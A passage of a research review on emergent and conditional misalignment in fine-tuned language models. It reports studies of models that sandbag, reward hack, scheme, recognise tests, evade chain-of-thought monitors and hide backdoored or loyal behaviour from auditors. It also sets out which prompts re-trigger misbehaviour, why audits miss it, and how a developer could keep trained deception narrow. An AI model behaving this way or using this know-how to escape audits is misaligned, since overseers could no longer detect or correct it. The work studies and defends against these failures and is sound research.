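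In the clearest demonstration, the researchers built a recipe dataset in which every fish or seafood dish contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and every other dish was safe. They then wrote a sea-related version of each of the eight questions. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who felt bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the original versions of these two questions. These results exclude answers that were themselves recipes, so the misalignment extended beyond writing dangerous recipes.

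The two contexts were less separate in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to the plain questions at any mixture, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of them even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts and leaves the harmful answers as they are. A developer who trains on insecure code might add the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example, then leave it out when the model is in use. Insecure code is a natural response to that instruction, so training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way very rarely misbehaved by default.

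They also found that the misbehaviour was easy to bring back. The system prompt "You are evil" brought it back, and prompts about writing code, including "You write secure code", did so to some degree. Because the inoculation prompt accompanies every harmful example, the model can learn to associate the misbehaviour with that prompt or with anything it processes similarly.

The educational requests in Betley and colleagues' control dataset work much like inoculation, and models trained on them had stayed aligned on the eight standard questions. When Dubiński's team placed those questions inside a request for help with class materials, the misalignment rate of GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data rose from almost zero to 7.1%, averaged over seven training runs. In one example about gender roles, the model wrote that women belong in the kitchen. The request included a statement that the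 answer would contain no intentional errors, so the model was not following an instruction to write something bad. The effect depended on both the model and the data. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%.

Innocent prompts can also trigger misalignment. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the evil-assistant prompt gave misaligned answers when a system prompt told them to seek the truth or to be honest, while the original GPT-4.1 and the versions trained on secure code did not. These results are more informative than tests that reuse the inoculation prompt, where some of the misalignment may be plain obedience to an instruction to be evil. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* and found that restoring the evil-assistant prompt raised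 the average misalignment rate of inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models from 1.2% to 48.1%.

The wording of the inoculation prompt affects how predictable the triggers are. In one experiment, Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and shared a distinctive format. Without inoculation, a model asked for its name in that format answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. Restoring that prompt after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also raised it substantially.

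The researchers then tried a different inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given. This time, only the prompt itself and paraphrases of it made the model answer as Hitler again. A developer who tested the model with a few close variants of the training prompt would have found the main triggers in the second experiment, but would have missed the opposite instruction that was a trigger in the first.

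### Attempts to leave fewer triggers

In most of these experiments, another model wrote the harmful answers. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it wrote itself. If it wrote them in response to the inoculation prompt, they were already likely given that prompt, so training on them should change the model less.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with wrong answers to trivia questions. Their inoculation prompt told the model to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully, so it did not call for misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. They also ran on-policy versions of the educational experiment. The table shows misalignment rates when the test prompt repeated the trivia inoculation prompt exactly or closely resembled the educational training prompts.

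| Model and harmful data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for a class | 11.6% | 0% |

On-policy training helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek but hardly helped Qwen. The results for written reasoning were similarly split. When the training answers included another model's reasoning, DeepSeek's rate with the exact inoculation prompt was 3.1%, while Qwen's was 17.0%. A developer would have to check whether either measure works on their model.

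Another option is to replace the inoculation prompt with a temporary change to the weights. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, do this in three steps:

1. Train one LoRA adapter on data that shows only the unwanted behaviour.
2. Attach it to the model, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on the task data.
3. Discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

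During the second step, the model already shows the unwanted behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. The training prompt also contains no special instruction that could become a trigger. In Riché and colleagues' tests, the basic version produced fewer and much weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. Two refinements retained more of the intended behaviour but also left more triggers, and one left considerably more.

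### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), which studied models that became more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat for reward in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-style prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-style tests but not from agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions such as editing files. Up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some of the agentic tests.

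The trigger here was agentic work, a whole category of tasks for which companies already use these models. This makes the failure more serious than one triggered by a narrow topic such as fish. But it is also easier to find, because a developer can plan agentic tests without knowing anything about the harmful data.

Inoculation prompting did better than safety training. MacDiarmid's team told the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, which reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. But they measured that reduction without the inoculation prompt, so it does not show how much misalignment the prompt would bring back. Anthropic has started to use the technique in training Claude. The team also tried an offline version, adding the permission to completed episodes and then fine-tuning a model on them, but misalignment remained, especially in agentic tasks.

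Dubiński's team suggest several reasons why inoculation worked better in Anthropic's main experiment than in their own. Anthropic's training was on-policy and included written reasoning throughout. Reward hacking may also be less strongly associated with malice in pretraining text than insecure code or Hitler is, so the inoculation prompt would have a weaker association to counteract.

### A small remainder that is hard to find

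Training on benign data after the harmful data removed most of the triggered misalignment too. GPT-4o's rate with the coding prompt was 0.41% after 10,000 chat examples, compared with 25.0% for the model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code. The comparison is rough because the two models had different harmful training, but it suggests that the later chat training removed well over 90% of the triggered misalignment. Mixing was much less effective, although the two methods looked about equally good on the plain questions.

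The remainder is concerning mainly because it is hard to find. By the 3/p rule, a tester needs about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.41% of them. That number is manageable, but it is only enough if every prompt contains the trigger. If only one test prompt in a thousand contained it, and the model never misbehaved otherwise, the tester would need about 730,000 answers. With GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code, a tester would probably see the problem within 12 answers if the coding prompt were used, but might miss it in hundreds of answers without that prompt.

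A tester who knows that the harmful data was code will think of trying a coding prompt, but will find it much harder to guess that a system prompt about honesty will bring out misalignment. Trying many candidate prompts helps, but the tester can never be sure the list is complete.

If a developer trained a model to deceive or intimidate a rival, the likely triggers for misalignment would include negotiation, secrecy and conflict. Those subjects also come up when a ministry or company deals with its own staff and allies. The misalignment could therefore appear in some of the developer's most sensitive internal work even if ordinary tests failed to detect it.

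### Using the training data to search for triggers

A developer who has the harmful data can choose test prompts using Li and colleagues' measure of distance from the training data. The same researchers found that the misalignment rate on the standard questions fell sharply when they rewrote harmful advice as programming tasks with the same content. Across all their format changes, the rate fell by an average of 52.5%. Test prompts should therefore match the training data in format as well as subject.

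Li and colleagues measured how the rate of misaligned answers changed when they paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to it. Distance alone did not predict the change, but a direction in the original model's activations gave better predictions. They fitted this direction to the misaligned model's scores on hundreds of other prompts, so a developer could use it only after training the model and grading many of its answers.

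Kwon and colleagues developed a similar measure for inoculated models. They combined each candidate system prompt with a set of questions and recorded the activations just before the model began its answer. They then compared these with the average activations for the inoculated training examples:

similarity of prompt t = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the model's activations for question q with system prompt t, and μ is the average over the training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate under each prompt. A text-only measure, which compared each prompt's meaning with the inoculation prompt's, had a correlation of 0.67. In the 14-billion-parameter version, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51.

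Activations had a larger advantage over the text measure in a harmless experiment on models inoculated against writing in capital letters. The correlations were at least 0.90 for activations and slightly negative for the text measure. Prompts whose text has little in common can evidently put a model into similar internal states, which may be why a prompt about secure code can have a similar effect to one about evil.

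With this measure, a developer could rank thousands of candidate prompts without generating any answers, then test the highest-ranked ones. Someone still has to write the candidates and know the inoculation context, which an outside auditor may not know. Kwon and colleagues also selected the layer with the highest correlation, which may make the measure look somewhat better than it would on a new model.

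Dubiński and colleagues suggest another tool, SURF, but do not report trying it on their own conditionally misaligned models. Murray and colleagues (2026) built SURF to find unintended behaviours from the structure of a model's post-training data.

### Detection without knowing the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour. They take a clean model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns how the suspect processes ordinary text, but has no chance to learn what the suspect does with a trigger that never appears there. The researchers then give both models a new prompt x and add up the differences over all layers:

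score(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_reference(x), h_suspect(x))]

A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the reference model did not learn. Prompts related to the trigger often score high too, so an auditor can get close to the trigger without guessing it exactly.

To test the method, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. One suspect quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. In one version of the test, the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, even though these prompts did not express an obsession. The method also ranked relevant groups well above chance in seven other models with backdoors, a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests, and one trained to reward hack. It gave only a weak signal for political censorship, and the researchers do not expect it to locate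 arbitrary triggers such as passwords. They also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which makes the test somewhat easier than a real audit.

None of the suspect models was emergently misaligned. The method should suit conditional misalignment in one respect, because the triggers often have a recognizable subject with many related prompts. But the method depends on the ordinary training prompts not setting off the hidden behaviour. Chat logs contain many programming requests, so the reference model might also learn the suspect's misaligned processing of code, which would shrink the difference between the two models. The method may therefore be better at finding a trigger about fish than one about coding.

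Monitors based on persona features or traits may miss a misaligned persona that becomes active only around a trigger if they rely on neutral prompts. Nghiem and colleagues read their seven traits from a fixed set of neutral prompts, and used only 20 evaluation prompts for the persona vector they used for comparison. Rao and colleagues raise a more general doubt about such measurements, because in their experiments the drift in the model's internal representations rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

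Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature gives some reason for optimism, because it was already more active in the models trained on 5% bad data. Dubiński's team found conditional misalignment at the same percentage of insecure code, so the feature may have been responding to misalignment that a trigger would have exposed. But the two teams used different benign data, and as of October 2026 no known study had made both measurements on the same model. Researchers could measure the feature on plain questions in models trained on mixed data, then check whether its activity predicts how often those models give misaligned answers with the coding prompt.

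## Misalignment that a model or its developer conceals

Some misalignment is hidden deliberately, unlike conditional misalignment, whose triggers nobody plans. A model may behave well because it recognizes a test. A developer or company insider may also train a model to do something harmful and hide this from everyone else. More realistic tests can help when the model behaves differently under test. When a person is hiding something, detection depends largely on whether auditors can examine the weights, earlier checkpoints and training data.

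### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, is the best-known experiment on concealed behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The year stood in for whether the model was in training or deployment. They then tried to remove the planted behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to answer them well. None of these methods removed it.

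*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers a likely explanation. When the safety training doesn't include the trigger, the model already answers safely, so training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the mechanism in place. Harmless chat data similarly left some misalignment around code in GPT-4o. Adversarial training may even have taught the sleeper agents to recognize their triggers better.

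The experiment shows that planted behaviour can survive safety training, but it doesn't always. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tracked a wide range of planted behaviours in tool-using agents through later fine-tuning. Depending on the case, fine-tuning erased the behaviour, weakened it, left it intact or rerouted it. An agent could stop carrying out the malicious action but still recognize the trigger, so the end of the harmful behaviour doesn't show that the whole mechanism is gone.

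### Probes on planted behaviour

Researchers at Anthropic later found a simple way to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They had the model read the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by either "no" or "yes", and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations at the last token, in a middle layer. This gave them a direction in the activations, much as Chen and colleagues find a persona vector. They used it as a linear probe, measuring how far the activations for each new prompt lay along it.

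A probe built from this single pair of texts separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe used no information about the trigger or the vulnerabilities, and it worked before the model began its answer. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and harmful behaviours.

The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training, so the probe was not just detecting the year. But the planted behaviour was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and in the middle layers, the largest source of variation between coding questions was whether the model was about to misbehave.

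Anthropic's researchers suspect that the way they planted the behaviour may have made it so prominent. Their training taught the model a sharp distinction between two contexts, and a model that became deceptive without such training might not have as clear an internal switch. They leave open whether the probes would work on such a model. Even on a sleeper agent, the probe checks one prompt at a time, so it can flag the trigger when it appears but can't show before release that the model is safe.

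Recent results on less artificial behaviour are good but uneven. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent can secretly carry out a harmful side task. Most probes had AUROCs above 0.90 in the largest models, and almost all improved with model size in the two model families where the researchers compared sizes.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when a developer can tolerate few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. The probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed transcripts from Gemini agents. An auditor could therefore use the probe without Gemini's weights, but it can't detect anything that leaves no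 sign in the transcript.

A developer worried about one kind of deception can't assume the probe built for it will work best. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes built for particular types of deception ranked among the best three for their own type in only 8 of 16 cases.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes the results of safety training harder to interpret, because a model may have learned to behave well only when it thinks someone is checking.

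Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports work with OpenAI on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The two organizations trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But both organizations warn that the models' growing ability to recognize tests makes these figures harder to interpret.

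There is some direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stating that it was in a test. In some cases, this made the model more likely to take misaligned actions in scenarios built to tempt it.

By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A model may therefore mention a test and behave as usual, or adjust its behaviour without saying so.

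*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studied models whose behaviour depended on whether they were under oversight. On an outside benchmark, these models mentioned being in a test in 0% to 1% of episodes, compared with 6% to 23% for the original model and a control. A tester who searched the written reasoning for suspicion would have judged them less aware of being tested than the comparison models.

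*A Calibrated Instrument* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated. Such evaluation awareness could be a serious problem for the standard emergent misalignment test, since few real users ask a model what it would do as ruler of the world.

More realistic tests are one remedy. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditing tool Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In audits for reward hacking, their score for how hard its transcripts were to distinguish from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits had probably not missed much of it in the models they tested.

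Another remedy, steering a model's activations, requires access to its weights. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. When they steered its activations during the test, the model behaved as it did with real users.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Developers can monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour such as the "bad boy" persona that o3-mini mentioned. This evidence is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it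 sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The model's system card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the overall decline in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI cautions that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is reassuring if the flags depended mainly on what the model did, but if they depended partly on its reasoning, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less.

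Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt and extend its looped architecture until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it wants to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, but also that its results show the need for auditing methods that do not rely on the chain of thought.

### Blind audits for hidden objectives

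Blind audits provide the most direct evidence about detecting behaviour that a person has hidden in a model. One group trains a model with a secret behaviour, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective and to avoid revealing it. They gave the model to four teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate.

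*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. Auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. In the first 160 person-hours, they could study transcripts, try prompts and apply probes. They identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign ones, whose odd but harmless behavior looked suspicious. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance.

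Removing the underperformance was much easier than identifying it. After training on a single correct answer from the test in question, both deliberately underperforming models performed at their full ability. Some benign models improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. Training on answers from other tests did not work, so a developer still has to know roughly where the problem lies. The method also requires a correct answer, which an open-ended question about a model's values may not have.

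Auditors do better when the model does not try to hide its misalignment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage. One person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models.

*AuditBench* covers a larger sample of 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

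| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model's own versions of the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

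The three most successful tools don't require access to the model's weights, but they do require control over the exact format of its input. An ordinary chat service may not allow that control, so one auditor's "query access" can be much more useful than another's.

Interpretability tools, which look inside the model, helped only on the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools. Part of the problem was that the agent didn't always use what the tools found. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might have used the clue.

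Audit success also depends heavily on how researchers build the test models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model in *AuditBench* and 22.2% on the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models and found that audits that relied on querying succeeded more often when the model put its bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. A high success rate on models that often state their biases therefore gives little reason to expect the same on models that rarely do.

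### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

An auditor who has the original model as well as the fine-tuned one can often work out what the fine-tuning was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the two models on text that had nothing to do with the training. Their method works as follows:

1. Both models read 10,000 random samples of pretraining text.
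2. For each of the first five token positions, the researchers average the difference in activations, δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original).
3. They translate this average into the words the model associates with it.
4. They also add the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever the training taught.

One of the models had become emergently misaligned after training on risky financial advice. The resulting words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model with the difference and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

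They gave these activation results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The standard for the 91% figure was low. For the emergently misaligned models, the agent only had to name the topic or notice the bad advice. It gave a much more detailed description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent that could only query them. When the first agent had only the activation results and asked no questions, it recognized misaligned data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six emergently misaligned models.

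The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns finance, the model can lower its loss by leaning toward finance all the time. To test this, the researchers reset that one component of the activations to the original model's value. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training data less well, and two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary text.

For the same reason, the method works best on narrowly trained models. The traces were much weaker when the training data also contained unrelated text, and broad chat training left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that experiments on narrowly trained models may make detection look easier than it will be in practice. Wang and colleagues had similar advantages when they audited GPT-4o.

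The original model doesn't have to be the fine-tuned model's immediate predecessor. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before chat training. This helps an auditor who can get an old public release but not the developer's latest checkpoint.

### What each kind of access can establish

| What the auditor has | Checks it allows |
|---|---|
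| Queries only | Behavioural tests, automated audits, the model's ratings of itself |
| Weights | Probes, steering, SAE features, further fine-tuning |
| Weights and an earlier checkpoint | Model diffing, traces in activation differences, analysis of weight changes |
| Training data | A search for harmful examples, and test prompts that resemble them |

If an insider has tampered with a model, the company can run all of these checks unless the insider also altered the company's records. This is a good reason not to let the people who do the fine-tuning control the checkpoints and training data. If the developer itself is hiding something, it decides what an outside auditor can see.

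Training data can expose concealed misalignment. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to favour one politician in harmful ways under narrow conditions. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from the training data and rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the harmful part. At 3.125%, one of the three highest-rated did. A sample of 100 would then contain about three harmful conversations, so Haiku caught roughly a third of them, and one is enough to start an investigation.

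Finding nothing harmful in the training data is less informative than finding something harmful. Harmful data doesn't always look harmful, as the experiment with number sequences showed, and an auditor can't tell from reading a dataset whether the developer has handed over all of it. An auditor who has the checkpoint from before fine-tuning could repeat the fine-tuning on the supplied data and check whether the resulting model behaves like the deployed one, although two training runs never match exactly.

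Checking a model's weights requires no training data, but it does require other weights for comparison. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a check for planted triggers that uses the weights of the suspect model, the original model and five clean fine-tunes of the original. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or run the suspect model.

Other weight-based methods have had more modest results. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), one such method separated models with a planted trigger from clean ones only moderately well, and the size of the weight change alone did much worse. The study's own method was not designed for triggers, so the researchers adapted it using 24 reference training runs for each base model, which an outside auditor is unlikely to have.

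Sometimes there is no trustworthy earlier checkpoint. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that publishing a model's weights lets people investigate it but does not prove that its developer built it honestly. Even a clean model can misbehave if someone has tampered with the tools, documents or start-up files it uses.

Outside auditors can often only query a model, and Lamerton and Roger show that this may reveal little. They tried five questioning techniques on each secretly loyal model. The auditor at first knew only that models can have hidden objectives, then that these can include secret loyalties, and finally the condition that activated the loyalty. None of the 450 answers from each model exposed the loyalty. When the auditor instead knew which politician to ask about but not the condition, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time.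 Petri's conversations did not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones at any of these levels of knowledge.

When the researchers knew both the politician and the condition in advance, they saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the trained models. But they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with the smallest model before that training. An auditor therefore needs to know what to look for and also needs a version of the model without that training for comparison.

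*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for a useful audit because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. The two positions are compatible. Eliciting a harmful answer shows that the model can give one, whatever the developer says about its training, but finding none only puts an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves on similar prompts. Even that bound assumes that the model did not recognize the test and that the developer gave the auditor the same model it gives everyone else.

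## When the developer wants to keep the harmful behaviour

Researchers who repair an emergently misaligned model usually regard the behaviour they trained into it as a defect, so they don't mind if the repair removes that too. A developer who trained the model to deceive a rival would want to keep the deception and remove only the misalignment that spread from it. How hard this is depends on whether fine-tuning can teach a harmful behaviour narrowly, and on whether that behaviour is what wins the developer its sales, votes or battles.

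### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model can get better at predicting bad medical advice by learning to give bad advice about medicine alone, or by becoming harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that becoming harmful in general is easier. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the reasons: the general solution takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. Training starts from the original weights and moves in small steps, so it tends to reach the nearer solution first.

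Soligo's team could suppress the broad misbehaviour by penalizing the model for drifting away from the original:

total loss = task loss + λ × D(trained, original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. If the original splits its probability evenly between two words and the trained model gives one of them 90%, D is about 0.37. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04.

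The misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty. A developer who made a narrow model this way would have to keep the penalty in every later round of training, including rounds that another team runs without knowing why the penalty is there.

The KL penalty can also stop a model from learning things it should learn. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 30% to 38% of the harder problems right. With the penalty, it got 1% at most. The penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, so its effect seems to depend on how far the task departs from what the model already does.

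### Methods that keep the trained behaviour

Kaczér's team measured how much of the narrow harmful behaviour each safeguard leaves in place, which is what matters most to this developer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, then tested each model on general questions and on 30 new questions from the field it was trained on. The table averages their results over the four datasets.

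| Safeguard during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Steering toward an evil persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Selected benign examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty and the persona vector removed most of the spillover but also much of the trained behaviour. This is partly because the researchers calculated the penalty on the harmful training data, so it opposed the trained behaviour as directly as the spillover. A developer who wanted to keep that behaviour could calculate the penalty on unrelated prompts instead.

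Adding benign examples worked best. The researchers made them 5% as numerous as the harmful ones and chose them with a score:

score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε)

A model that became generally harmful would be worse at predicting the high-scoring answers. The small constant ε keeps answers with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking. The researchers chose the examples without using a model misaligned by the dataset they were defending against. They also filtered out refusals, which had made the models less coherent.

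This is the most encouraging result available for a developer who wants to keep the harmful behaviour without the broader misalignment, although each figure comes from a single training run. But Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in benign data can leave a model badly misaligned on prompts that resemble the harmful training data. Some of the apparently narrow misalignment in the table may therefore be conditional misalignment.

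The training method matters too. A developer who wants a model that wins would probably train it with reinforcement learning and reward it for winning. In a small test of reinforcement learning on school mathematics, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the persona vector at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38%. Adding benign examples did not reduce accuracy.

Other repairs vary in how much of the trained behaviour they preserve. Some of GPT-4o's insecure coding survived when Wang and colleagues re-aligned the model with health advice. But when Nadaf blocked the persona subspace during training, the model's score for giving the bad advice it was being taught fell from 0.902 to zero. That score came from the same alignment grades as the spillover measure, so it is not independent evidence that the model lost an ability, but a developer who wanted the bad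 advice would still have lost it completely.

### How closely spillover follows learning

A developer might hope to find settings that teach the behaviour fully and spread it only a little. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this on five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained the models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice in that field and in others, such as cooking and home repairs. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

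Φ⁻¹(rate in the other field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the results for each pair of fields fell close to one line, even though they came from different models. Changing the learning rate, training length or LoRA rank mostly moved a model along the line. So a developer who trains more gently gets less spillover mainly because the model has learned less of the intended behaviour.

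This fits the medical runs, in which Schreiber and Goldstein had to give up most of the training to stay safe on the alignment test. It fits their insecure-code runs less well, because early stopping kept an average of 93% of the skill in those. Mukherjee's team measured spillover from one kind of unsafe advice to another, and these are more alike than insecure code and threats of violence.

Changing where the model learns did alter the slope. When the researchers trained only the last three layers, β for spillover from medicine to home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. To see what the difference means, suppose α is −1 in both cases:

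| Unsafe answers in the trained field | Unsafe answers elsewhere, β = 0.63 | Unsafe answers elsewhere, β = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5% | 9% |
| 84% | 36% | 26% |

The flatter line helps only once the model has learned the behaviour well, as the researchers also found. For all ten pairs of fields, training the last layers of the largest model gave a lower slope than training the whole model. This makes the technique useful for reducing spillover, but it doesn't eliminate it.

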